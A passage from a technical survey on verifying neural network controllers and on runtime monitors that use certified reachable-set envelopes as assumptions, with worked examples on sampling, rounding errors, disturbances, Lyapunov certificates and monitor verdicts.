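The problem the tools simplified is VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that gives a pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb", once per second. It uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network scores all nine options. The option with the best score becomes the next advisory.

This causes trouble because the command can jump between opposite advisories for two almost identical states, and no smooth function describes the change. As with Verisig's quadrotor, the tool has to follow every command that a computed set allows, and here it must also switch to a different network for each one. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for such systems, so their developers wrote special algorithms for this problem. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that only one advisory is possible for the whole set.

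The pilot adds a further choice, because most advisories permit three different accelerations. Over ten steps, that allows up to 59,049 sequences. The tools avoid them by fixing a rule in advance, so that the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. Under these rules, the tools decide each case in less than half a second:

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
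|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | safe | safe |
| −22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| −25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| −28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

The violations also apply to the original problem, since a pilot may act that way. The proofs don't necessarily carry over, because picking the worst acceleration at each second may not produce the worst encounter overall. The first row therefore doesn't show whether every sequence of choices is safe.

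### Training controllers that are easier to verify

In the navigation problem, a robot has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 seconds. Two controllers are compared on this task, and both are networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained the standard controller with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the robust one, they replaced each training state with a small set of states, computed the set of resulting outputs and adjusted the weights using the whole set.

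CORA proved the requirement in 2.3 seconds for the robust controller and in 412 seconds for the standard one, for which it had to split the start set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach used 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one, and JuliaReach could handle only the robust one. The task, plant and network architecture are the same in both cases, so the weights must account for the difference. The robust controller is probably easier to verify because set-based training favours networks whose output changes little when the input does. Such a network turns a set of states into a narrower set of commands, so the computed sets grow more slowly.

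The comparison covers one controller of each kind, and the competition report doesn't give their driving performance, so the effect of this robustness on performance is unclear. Tian and colleagues' method gives all states in a grid cell the same command, and they report that their controllers earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary ones. Their tool, BBReach, uses only the network's command for each cell, so the network can have any size and any activation functions. BBReach also merges neighbouring cells into larger boxes, which keeps the number of sets from growing exponentially over time.

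Training of this kind helps most with controllers that do not exist yet. A developer who is free to choose the controller can train several and keep one that a tool can prove safe.

### Controllers that read camera images

All the controllers in the competition receive a few measured quantities, such as a distance or a speed, but many modern controllers receive a camera image. Verisig, POLAR and NNV cannot analyse such a loop directly, because no equation gives the image that the camera would take in a given state, and because errors build up as a set of states passes through thousands of pixels (Geng, Li et al., 2025, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*). Researchers therefore replace the camera with a model, and their proofs apply to the loop that contains this model.

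*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce realistic images from the state and a few random numbers. Connecting the GAN to the controller gives one larger network that turns a state into a command, which existing tools can analyse. The test case was an aircraft that follows the centreline of a taxiway. To make the analysis tractable, the researchers shrank colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). That reduces each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced the GAN with a smaller network that imitates it.

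The random numbers account for differences between images of the same state, but they have no physical meaning. Nobody knows which range corresponds to real conditions, so the analysis has to allow a wide one. Geng and colleagues argue that this makes the set of images far larger than anything the camera would produce. They instead use a network that computes a single image from each state, with no random input. In training, they give more weight to the pixels that influence the controller, which they find by covering small patches of an image and measuring how much the command changes. They also penalise the network if the controller responds differently to the artificial image than to the real one. On four test problems, the computed range for how well a run meets its requirement was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

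Geng and colleagues also changed how the tool splits the start set. If a piece stays undecided because it contains both good and bad starting states, tighter bounds would not help, so they cut it along the estimated border between the two. If it stays undecided because the bounds are too loose, they cut it along the state variable that changes the controller's commands most, since the variable with the widest range isn't necessarily the one that changes the image most. On an image-based CartPole problem with a fixed time budget, this reduced the undecided share of the start set from 21.88 to 8.18 percent.

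But a model with one image per state leaves out changes in light and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) represents this variation with physically meaningful inputs. Its network takes the state and a few quantities such as the lighting, each within a stated range, so a proof covers every combination of conditions in those ranges. The proof also covers light that changes abruptly from one control step to the next, which is unrealistic but makes it more general. The network reproduced unseen images more accurately than earlier GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

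One analysis was tested on a car that has to brake in an emergency. With an existing GAN and greyscale images, it decided the whole start set, while the best earlier method had left 38 percent undecided. This improvement comes from the analysis alone, which combines simulation, splitting, several control steps at once and a backward computation from the unsafe states. For colour images, which had no previously published results, the same study used its own image model and decided more than 80 percent of the start set. In both cases, parts of the start set where the analysis found a failing run count as decided.

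*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) analyzes an aircraft taxiing controller without using artificial images. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from the camera image, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The paper replaces the camera and the network with the true state plus a bounded error, and takes the bound from the errors on a set of test images. The aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the bound covers up to 99.68 percent of those errors, which leaves out about one in 300. The proof fails with a bound that covers 99.7 percent, although other settings of the steering formula are still safe at that level.

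Their method divides the state space into a grid and computes, for every grid point, how close the worst possible errors can bring the system to failure. This avoids the wrapping effect. In their comparison on a rover with three state variables, the set of states that NNV could not rule out as dangerous was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs. The grid for the taxiing problem has 101 points per variable, about a million in all. An equally fine grid for a twelve-variable quadrotor would have about $10^{24}$ points.

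## What a certified envelope promises and what it takes for granted

An envelope is computed for a model, so it covers the real system only if the model fits. The full guarantee is a conditional statement. Suppose that

1. the starting state $x(0)$ lies in $X_0$;
2. the plant follows $x'(t) = f(x(t), u_i, w(t))$, where the disturbance $w(t)$, for example wind, never leaves a stated set $W$;
3. the controller reads the state at the times $i\delta$ with an error $e_i$ from a stated set $E$, and holds the input $u_i = N(x(i\delta) + e_i)$ constant until the next reading;
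4. the deployed program computes the same function $N$ that the tool analysed;
5. the tool's sets contain everything they are meant to enclose.

Then, for every control step $i$ up to the horizon, the state stays in $F_i$ from time $i\delta$ to time $(i+1)\delta$.

The cruise control problem includes no disturbance and no measurement error, so $W$ and $E$ contain only zero. This makes the proof easier but the premises stricter, because the real cars would have to follow the equations exactly. If a premise fails, the run may still stay inside the envelope, but the proof no longer guarantees it. A state outside the envelope shows that at least one premise was false, so a runtime monitor can check for such states.

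### The starting state

In the cruise control problem, both cars start with an acceleration of exactly zero. If the ego car is accelerating at 0.1 m/s² when the lead car brakes, its run starts outside $X_0$ and the proof doesn't cover it. The quadrotor in the 2026 competition also starts with all its angles and rotation rates at exactly zero, but a real drone is always tilted a little. An analyst can replace these zeros with small ranges, but the quadrotor then has twelve uncertain state variables instead of six, which makes the proof harder.

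### Sampling and delay

The single pendulum in the 2026 competition shows how much the third premise can matter. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the requirement in 0.6 to 4.1 seconds. immrax, which assumes the network reacts continuously, reported a violation after 0.03 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues show a simulated run in which the pendulum starts at the largest angle and velocity and its angle does not fall below 1 in time.

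These results don't contradict each other, because the tools analysed different systems. The one-variable example with the plant $x' = u$, one-second control steps and the command $u = -0.5x$ shows a similar difference. From the start set $[1, 2]$, the sampled system reaches $[0.5, 1]$ after one second. If the controller reacts continuously, the state follows $x' = -0.5x$ and reaches only about $[0.61, 1.21]$. The requirement that $x$ be at most 1 after one second therefore holds only with sampling. Sampling helps here because the controller keeps applying the strong command it chose at the start of the step.

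With a stronger controller, sampling can destabilize the system. If $u = -2.5x$, continuous feedback shrinks the state to 8 percent of its value within a second, but the sampled system overshoots to $-1.5x$ and then swings further out at every step. A proof for one kind of feedback therefore does not carry over to the other, and immrax's fast cruise control result does not cover a car whose controller acts ten times per second.

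The sampled model is also an idealisation, since it assumes that the network computes its command instantly. Suppose each command in the example arrives one step late and so responds to the previous reading. If the state is 2 and the previous reading was also 2, the next states are 1, 0 and −0.5. Without the delay, the state would never become negative.

### A formula or the differential equation

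Some tools analyse a step-by-step formula in place of the plant's differential equation. The simplest such formula is Euler's, which the competition uses to define discrete-time versions of its problems:

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))\,\Delta t.$$

For the equation $x' = x$ with $x(0) = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$, the forward Euler method gives 2.594 after one second, while the true solution is 2.718. A tool could correctly prove that the Euler values stay below 2.6 during that second, even though the true solution exceeds this limit.

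Xie and Alanwar's proofs are based on the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which is much more accurate. In the same example, its error after one second is about 0.000002. The error per step is of order $h^5$ for a step of length $h$, so halving the step divides that error by about 32.

A proof about a formula also covers only the sampling times, whereas the conditional above covers every moment within a step. For example, the competition's proofs for the collision avoidance system VerticalCAS cover only whole seconds, because the problem defines both the system and its requirement only at those times.

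### Rounding errors and bugs

The proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round every intermediate result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for cases in which rounding makes a proven claim false. They used networks that classify images, and the claim was that no small change to the pixels of a given image would change its classification. The verifier, MIPVerify, is meant to either prove such a claim or find a counterexample. Their search works as follows:

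1. They dim an image until the verifier can only just prove the claim. If they dimmed it by another ten-millionth of its original brightness, the proof would fail.
2. They use the verifier to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the classification.
3. They add random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors alter the classification.

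The test covered 64 images, half handwritten digits and half small colour photographs. Each image was tested with five ways in which the software library PyTorch can compute the same network on ordinary and graphics processors. In 82 of the 320 cases, the test found an image that the verifier had ruled out. It did so in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but less accurate, and in 50 of the 256 cases that used the other four methods. Many of the other attempts failed because the verifier ran out of time, so the true number could be higher than 82.

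Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, which computes looser bounds. It proved the claim for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones, so its looseness acted as a safety margin. That margin failed on a network Jia and Rinard designed themselves. The network has a neuron whose input never exceeds zero in exact arithmetic, so CROWN treats the neuron as always off. Rounding can push the input just above zero and switch the neuron on, and later layers can multiply its output by ten million.

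A verifier that accounts for its own rounding can still fail to bound the output that the deployed program computes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that for interval analysis and its variants, a bound on the network's exact output does not imply a bound on this computed output. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks could mislead every verifier they tested.

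A network can detect the order of operations by computing a sum of three numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0. Subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The network's other outputs can then depend on the result. Graphics processors may also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the deployed network may not be a fixed function.

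None of these experiments involved a control loop, and the images and networks were designed to cause failures. In cruise control, an error of a millionth of a metre per second squared in the car's acceleration changes its position by about a hundredth of a millimetre after five seconds. Rounding matters more when a proof has almost no margin or when the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust. It also matters more when the controller picks the option with the highest score, as VerticalCAS does, because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can reverse the advice.

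One remedy is to round every bound outwards and include the rounding errors of the deployed program. Jia and Rinard point out that such a proof holds only for the implementation it assumes, so they ask developers of these verifiers to state their requirements for the implementation. Another remedy is to restrict weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough relative to the possible rounding error, the program can remove the error completely by rounding, so the verifier and the deployed network compute the same function.

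The tool can also contain a bug or run with bad settings, which is why CORA's sets for Wang and colleagues' quadrotor failed to contain some simulated runs. Xie and Alanwar checked every certified set against many simulated runs and found no violations. This check is useful for catching gross errors, but it has the same limits as any simulation.

### Disturbances and recorded runs

The second premise covers both the size of $W$ and how the disturbance may change over time. In one competition problem, an unknown error of up to 0.0001 is added to a car's acceleration. JuliaReach models this error as an unknown constant, so the proof doesn't cover an error that changes during the run, such as one caused by wind.

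In a system that oscillates, a disturbance that varies over time can have a much larger effect than a constant one within the same bounds. Suppose a weight on a spring follows $x'' = -x + w$ and starts at rest at zero, with $w$ between −0.1 and 0.1. A constant disturbance moves it by at most 0.2. A disturbance that always pushes in the direction of motion adds 0.2 to the swing every half cycle, so the weight is 2 away from zero after five full cycles.

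Engineers often choose $W$ from recorded data. A model is reachset conformant to a set of recorded runs if its reachable sets contain every measurement in them. If a measurement lies outside, the engineers enlarge $W$ until it fits. For the plant $x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k)$ with the controller $u = -0.5x$, a recording might look like this:

| Step | State | Command | Predicted next state | Recorded next state | Difference |
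|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.030 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 1.030 | −0.515 | 0.515 | 0.490 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 0.490 | −0.245 | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.020 |

The model could not have produced this run without a disturbance. Adding $W = [-0.03, 0.03]$ makes the run possible and widens the envelope. From the start set $[1, 2]$, the state after one step now lies in $[0.47, 1.03]$ instead of $[0.5, 1]$.

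The recording does not prove that the disturbance always stays within 0.03, because a system that produces a disturbance of 0.05 once in a thousand steps could give the same three differences. More data makes such a system less plausible, but no finite number of runs can rule it out, so conformance testing can disprove a model but cannot prove it correct.

Statistics allows a weaker claim. If runs are independent and take place under the same conditions, the probability that the largest disturbance in a new run exceeds all those in $n$ earlier runs is at most $1/(n+1)$, or 1 percent after 99 runs. But conditions change as brakes wear and the weather varies. Choosing a larger $W$ makes it more credible that disturbances will stay within it, but the envelope becomes looser and may no longer prove the requirement.

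### Errors in the measured state

For their Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, which assumes the worst possible errors, Lin and colleagues combine the sensor, the controller $\pi$ and the plant into a single equation,

$$x' = f(x, \pi(x + e), d),$$

in which the only remaining inputs are the measurement error $e$ and the disturbance $d$.

In the taxiing problem, the error bounds cover 99.68 percent of the test errors, but the proof requires every error during the 20 seconds to be within them. If the camera takes one image per second and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 errors exceeds the bounds is about 6 percent. But consecutive images look alike, so large errors probably come in groups. The test images also come from a flight simulator, and the errors on a real runway may be larger.

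The error bounds can vary. Lin and colleagues also study a rover that estimates its position from camera images while driving in the dark. With the headlights off, the bound on the position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and the bound on the heading error by 0.02 radians per second. Switching on the lights resets both bounds to zero but uses a lot of energy. For each state, the analysis computes how long the rover can safely drive in the dark, and the rover switches on its lights before that time is up.

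Simulating 10,000 runs with random errors from every point of a grid of starting states missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found. The worst-case analysis is not exact either, because it solves its equation numerically on a grid, which raises the same question about discretisation as before.

### Beyond the horizon

The cruise control envelope ends after 5 seconds, and extending it indefinitely would make no sense with this model. The lead car starts at about 32 m/s and brakes at about 2 m/s², so it would stop after roughly 16 seconds. Under the model's equations, it would then start driving backwards.

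For other systems, a finite envelope can give a guarantee for all time. If the set at the end of some control step lies inside the start set, the same argument applies again from there, and so on forever. In the halving example, the start set $[-1, 1]$ leads to $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so a run that starts in $[-1, 1]$ never leaves it. Control theorists call a set with this property forward invariant.

A box is often not invariant even when the system is stable. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10 percent. The corner $(1, 1)$ of the square $[-1, 1]^2$ then moves to a point on one of the axes about 1.27 from the origin, which is outside the square. A disc centered at the origin is invariant, because rotation maps it onto itself and shrinking moves its points toward the origin.

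A Lyapunov function is a way to find such shapes. It assigns a number $V(x)$ to every state, which is zero at the state where the system should settle and positive everywhere else. If $g$ is the map from one state to the next, the requirement is

$$V(g(x)) \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x)$$

for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. $V$ then shrinks by at least the fraction $\kappa$ at every step, and the state approaches the target. For the rotating system, $V(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ works with $\kappa = 0.19$. The proof needs to check only one step from each state, however long the system runs.

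Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to check this condition with α,β-CROWN, the verifier inside CROWN-Reach. The verifier accepts only boxes, but the condition usually holds only on a region with another shape. They therefore choose a box $B$ and a limit $\rho$, and ask the verifier to prove for every $x$ in $B$ that one of two things is true:

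- $V(x) \ge \rho$, so the state lies outside the region of interest;
- $V$ shrinks as required, and the next state $g(x)$ is still in $B$.

The region where $V(x) < \rho$ within the box is then invariant, and every run that starts there converges to the target. If the verifier can't reach a result for the whole box, it splits the box and checks the pieces, tens of thousands at a time, on a graphics processor.

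A disturbance may keep the state from converging, but the state can still be confined. Suppose each step satisfies $V(x_{k+1}) \le (1 - \kappa)V(x_k) + \nu$, where $\nu$ is the most the disturbance can add. If $\rho$ is at least $\nu/\kappa$ and the state stays in the box, then once $V$ is at or below $\rho$, it remains there. In the halving example with disturbances of up to 0.03, $V(x) = |x|$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.03$, so the smallest such $\rho$ is 0.06, and a state within 0.06 of zero stays within 0.06 of zero.

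For a differential equation, $V$ must fall at a rate of at least $\kappa V(x)$ along every run. The verifier must also show that the motion points inwards wherever the region touches the edge of the box. Li and colleagues leave out a small set around the target, so their proof shows that runs enter this set and stay there, but not that they reach the target exactly.

If the goal is only to stay safe, a barrier function is enough. This is a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. If the rate of change of $h$ is always at least $-\alpha h(x)$ for some positive $\alpha$, then $h$ cannot fall below zero, so the state never leaves the region.

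These certificates also have to match the controller's timing. With continuous feedback, $V(x) = x^2$ is a valid Lyapunov function for the controller $u = -2.5x$, but the same controller is unstable with one-second control steps. A certificate for the sampled map covers only the sampling times unless a tool also encloses the motion between them.

Someone also has to find a suitable $V$ or $h$. Li and colleagues train one as a neural network together with the controller, using the verifier's bounds in the training objective. On a two-dimensional quadrotor model, this produced a system that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone. But a proof that covers unlimited time requires its premises to hold throughout. A gust that exceeds $W$ after an hour invalidates it just as much as one in the first second.

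## The envelope as an assumption in a runtime monitor

An envelope rules out most continuations of what a monitor has observed, so the monitor can decide early whether some requirements are met. The envelope also lets it detect some cases where the premises behind the proof fail.

### Verdicts under an assumption

Think of a run as an infinite sequence of states and of a property as the set of runs that fulfil it. An assumption $A$ is also a set of runs, the ones that the monitor treats as possible. Let $A_u$ be the runs in $A$ that agree with the observations $u$ so far. The monitor reports

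- "assumption refuted" if $A_u$ is empty;
- "true" if every run in $A_u$ has the property;
- "false" if no run in $A_u$ has it;
- "undecided" otherwise.

The monitor has to test for the empty set first. Otherwise a run outside $A$ would meet the conditions for both "true" and "false", since any statement about all members of an empty set holds.

An envelope with the sets $F_0, \dots, F_{K-1}$ gives the assumption $A$ that the state stays in $F_i$ throughout each control step $i$ up to the horizon. After the horizon, $A$ does not constrain the state.

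If $A$ contains all sequences of states, no observation can refute it, and the other three verdicts are those of an ordinary monitor. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) introduced these three verdicts for properties written in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "every request is eventually answered". *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification* (Leucker, 2012), *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) and *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) later added assumptions.

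Their definitions differ most in what happens when a run leaves $A$. In Leucker's definition, the conditions for "true" and "false" then both hold, and there is no rule for choosing between them. Henzinger and Saraç consider only observations that some run in $A$ can produce, so the case never comes up. Cimatti and colleagues add a fourth verdict for it, listed above as "assumption refuted". A monitor for a physical system needs this verdict because the premises of an envelope can fail.

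Leucker wanted to control how much computation a monitor requires. Before the first observation, $A_u$ is all of $A$, so a verdict of "true" means that every run of the model has the property. If the model describes the system exactly, the monitor must therefore solve the full verification problem before the run begins. A coarser model makes this easier but leaves more verdicts open until the run supplies observations. A model that permits every sequence gives the ordinary monitor. Even with a coarse model, Leucker's construction can produce a monitor exponentially larger than the model. For simple limits on the state, a monitor that uses a finished envelope avoids this work because it only compares readings with stored sets.

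Henzinger and Saraç ask whether a monitor can ever reach a verdict. They call a property monitorable under the assumption $A$ if every finite observation that $A$ permits has a finite continuation, also permitted by $A$, after which the verdict is "true" or "false".

Cimatti and colleagues study systems that a monitor can only partly observe. In their framework, an observation is a condition on the state, such as "the speed is between 29 and 31", and $A_u$ contains the runs in $A$ that meet every condition so far. Their monitor keeps two sets of model states: those the system could be in now if the run is going to satisfy the property, and those it could be in now if the run is going to violate it. The verdict depends only on which of the two sets is empty. The monitor updates both sets with each new observation, so its work per observation doesn't grow with the length of the run.

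This approach was tried on a model of a bottling line. Each bottle receives one ingredient at the first position and another at the second, and every bottle at the third position must contain both. A fault can stop the filling, and the monitor cannot observe faults. In one run with a fault at step 4, the monitor that used the model reported a violation at step 6, when the bottle was still at the first position. The monitor without the model could report it only at step 10, after the bottle had reached the third position.

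These monitors can also be reset. They then evaluate the property from that moment on, but still exclude whatever earlier observations ruled out. Suppose $p$ must never occur and the assumption is that it occurs at most once. After the first $p$, the monitor reports "false". After a reset, it reports "true", because $p$ cannot occur again under the assumption. A second $p$ would refute the assumption.

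Other work extends the approach beyond finite models. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) covers systems with infinitely many states. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) covers properties with time limits and allows observations to be uncertain in both value and time.

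### Why an over-approximation gives correct verdicts

Suppose the actual run lies in $A$ and agrees with the observations. Then it lies in $A_u$, so $A_u$ isn't empty and the monitor cannot report a refutation. If every run in $A_u$ has the property, the actual run has it too, and if none has it, neither does the actual run.

This argument requires that the sensor stay within its stated error and that the actual run lie in $A$. If the sensor exceeds its stated error, the actual run may be inconsistent with the observations. If the envelope is sound, the second condition follows from the premises of the proof, such as that the run starts in the permitted set and the disturbance stays within its bounds.

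With an under-approximation, the actual run may lie outside $A$ even if every premise holds. The example system halves its state at each step, from a start between 1 and 2. Suppose an engineer simulates it from 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 and uses the range of the results, [0.5, 0.9], as the set for step 1. For the property "x is at most 0.9 at step 1", the monitor then reports "true" before the run starts. This verdict can be wrong, because a run from 2 reaches 1. When the reading of 1 arrives, the monitor also wrongly reports a refutation, although the model allows this run.

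Tightening the assumption preserves every "true" or "false" verdict unless the observations refute the tighter assumption. Let $B$ be a subset of $A$. Then $B_u$ is a subset of $A_u$, so if every run in $A_u$ has the property, every run in $B_u$ has it too. Therefore, whenever the monitor with $A$ outputs "true", the monitor with $B$ outputs either "true" or "assumption refuted", and the same holds for "false". If the actual run lies in $B$, the observations cannot refute $B$, so the monitor with $B$ reaches every verdict that the monitor with $A$ reaches, at the same time or sooner. New observations also shrink $A_u$, so by the same argument a "true" verdict can later change only to "assumption refuted".

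How the envelope was tightened matters, though. A better tool can shrink the sets under the same assumptions, and the only drawback is computing time. An analyst can also shrink them by assuming more, for example that there is no wind, but the actual run is then less likely to stay within the smaller sets.

### A monitor for the halving system

The property is now "x is at most 1.2 at steps 1 to 3". The tight envelope for the halving system has upper limits of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at these steps, so it establishes before the run starts that the property holds. The loose envelope, which treats state and command as independent, has upper limits of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.875, so it can't establish in advance whether the property holds. The table shows what a monitor reports with each envelope.

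| Observation | Tight envelope | Loose envelope |
|---|---|---|
| None | true | undecided |
| 0.9 at step 1 | true | undecided |
| 0.9, 0.45 and 0.225 at steps 1 to 3 | true | true |
| 1.1 at step 1 | refuted | undecided |
| 1.3 at step 1 | refuted | false |
| 1.1 at step 1, sensor error up to 0.1 | true | undecided |

An exact reading of 1.1 at step 1 satisfies the limit of 1.2 but lies outside the tight envelope. The monitor must withdraw its earlier "true" verdict, because the proof behind it no longer applies to this run. The property may still hold. For example, if the run started at 2.2, outside the permitted range, it continues with 0.55 and 0.275, both within the limit. The loose envelope allows values up to 1.5 at step 1, so a monitor using it would miss the departure.

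To make the withdrawal less drastic, the monitor can store a second envelope with weaker premises. If a disturbance of up to 0.15 can act at each step, the upper limits become 1.15, 0.725 and 0.5125. All are below 1.2, so this envelope also proves the property, and a reading of 1.1 doesn't refute the envelope. The monitor can then report that the undisturbed model has failed but that the property still follows from the model that allows disturbances.

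A reading of 1.3 violates the property outright, but the monitor with the tight envelope reports only that the assumption has failed, because it checks the assumption first. A second monitor with no assumption should therefore run alongside it to report such violations.

Sensor error makes refutation harder. If the monitor's sensor can be off by 0.1, a reading of 1.1 means the state is between 1 and 1.2. The tight set contains 1, so the reading doesn't prove a departure. Only a reading above 1.1 does, so the monitor can miss a state as high as 1.2. These figures assume that the controller reads the state exactly. If it uses the same sensor, its commands are off by up to 0.05, and the set for step 1 grows from [0.5, 1] to [0.45, 1.05]. The monitor then needs a reading above 1.15 to prove a departure.

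### What a list of sets forgets

As a list of sets, the tight envelope doesn't record which state leads to which, so it allows any state in [0.5, 1] at step 1 to be followed by any state in [0.25, 0.5] at step 2. An exact reading of 0.9 at step 1 therefore doesn't narrow the range for step 2, even though the model permits only one successor, 0.45.

A functional enclosure keeps this information. Here it consists of the expressions $x(1) = 0.5x_0$ and $x(2) = 0.25x_0$, where $x_0$ is the starting state. From the reading of 0.9, the monitor can compute $x_0 = 1.8$ and then $x(2) = 0.45$. With a sensor error of up to 0.1, $x(1)$ is between 0.8 and 1, so $x_0$ is between 1.6 and 2 and $x(2)$ is between 0.4 and 0.5.

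For a nonlinear system, the expressions also have remainders. If each expression is within 0.01 of the true value, an exact reading of 0.9 puts $x_0$ between 1.78 and 1.82 and $x(2)$ between 0.435 and 0.465.

The functional enclosure permits fewer runs than the list, so by the result on tighter assumptions, a monitor that uses it loses no verdicts and may gain some. With the enclosure, the monitor can decide the property "x is at least 0.4 at step 2" as soon as it reads 0.9, while with the list the property is still undecided. It also detects more departures. For example, a state of 0.3 at step 2 lies in the list's set, but the enclosure rules it out after a reading of 0.9.

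Taylor models in the starting state have the necessary form. So do the stars in NNV's exact method, because they all keep the coefficients of the start set. With stars, a reading adds linear constraints on these coefficients, and a linear program gives the new range of any state variable. With Taylor models, the monitor has to enclose the solutions of polynomial inequalities, which takes more computation. A tool that replaces its sets with boxes after each step loses their dependence on the starting state, whichever representation it uses.

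### What remains to monitor after a proof

If the envelope already proves the property, the monitor's verdict starts as "true" and can only change to "assumption refuted", so the monitor only checks the premises. If the offline analysis returned "unknown", the monitor may also be able to use readings to determine whether the property holds for a single run, even though the tool could not prove it for all runs.

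The envelope may also prove only some parts of a requirement, and the monitor can then ignore those parts. Henzinger and Saraç describe a monitor that reads a sequence of symbols numbered from 0 to $k$ and checks that no symbol has ever occurred more often than the next-numbered symbol. This takes $k$ counters, one for each pair of neighbours. If an assumption guarantees the condition for $l$ of the pairs, $k - l$ counters are enough.

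This check can only refute the premises, because a state inside the envelope does not show that they hold. Suppose someone installs the wrong network in the halving system, with the command $-0.55x$ instead of $-0.5x$. A run from 1.5 passes through 0.675, 0.304 and 0.137. Each value lies in the tight set for its step, so checking against the list never reveals the wrong network. The functional enclosure reveals it at step 2 if the readings are exact, because 0.675 should lead to 0.338. With a sensor error of up to 0.1, the difference is too small to see. Even a run that has matched the model so far can deviate from it at the next step, for example in a sudden gust.

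### Unlimited time

If a property concerns only the first few steps, exact readings at every step always settle it by the last of those steps, so an envelope can only make the verdict earlier. For a property over unlimited time, whether the monitor can reach a verdict at all can depend on an assumption.

No finite observation can settle the property that every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement, because the run could continue with acknowledgements forever or with requests forever. Henzinger and Saraç add the assumption that if two requests come without an acknowledgement between them, there will never be another acknowledgement. Under this assumption, two requests in a row prove a violation. They can follow any observation that the assumption permits, so the property is monitorable.

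Cimatti and colleagues found similar effects in a standard collection of property patterns when they assumed that a certain signal can switch on at most twice. The assumption made eight of the patterns monitorable, and for 15 patterns the monitor reached some verdicts earlier. They concede that the assumption may look artificial.

Both assumptions restrict the whole future of the run, while an envelope restricts it only up to the horizon. A bounded envelope therefore cannot make the property "$p$ holds infinitely often" monitorable. Any observation that the envelope permits can be continued inside the envelope until the horizon has passed. After that, the run can satisfy $p$ at every step or at none, so the verdict is "undecided" whatever the monitor has observed.

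Henzinger and Saraç give general recipes for finding an assumption that makes a property monitorable, but these don't help here because, depending on the recipe, the result is the property itself, its negation or an assumption that no run satisfies. A certificate that covers unlimited time can help. If the halving system starts in $[-1, 1]$, its state stays within $[-0.5, 0.5]$ from step 1 on, so "x is at most 0.5" holds infinitely often, and the monitor can report this before the first reading.

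A stronger assumption can even make a monitorable property non-monitorable. In Henzinger and Saraç's example, the property requires that $a$ never occurs and that from some point on only $c$ occurs. Without an assumption, it is monitorable because an $a$ can always come next and would show that the property is false. Under the assumption that $a$ never occurs, no observation can settle it. This is consistent with the result on tighter assumptions, because the new assumption excludes only observations containing an $a$, and all the others were already undecided.

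### Filling the gaps between readings

So far the monitor has received a reading at every step. If one is missing, the other readings can sometimes replace it. Suppose the property is "x is at most 0.4 at step 2" and the monitor has only an exact reading of 0.18 at step 3. Using the functional enclosure, the monitor can calculate from this reading that x started at 1.44 and was 0.36 at step 2, so the property holds. With the list of sets, x could still have been as high as 0.5 at step 2, so the monitor can never decide whether the property holds.

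Gaps in sensor data are common when readings travel over a network or when sensors have to save energy. Many monitors fill these gaps by assuming that a value stays constant between readings or changes along a straight line, with no guarantee that the system behaved that way. Waga, André and Hasuo (2021), in *Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems*, instead use reachable sets computed from a bounding model, a deliberately coarse over-approximation of the system. Their bounding models switch between several modes, each limiting how fast the variables can change.

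In their main example, two vehicles drive close behind one another and report their positions to a server every ten seconds:

| Time (s) | Front vehicle (m) | Rear vehicle (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 |
| 10 | 123 | 117 |
| 20 | 203 | 201 |

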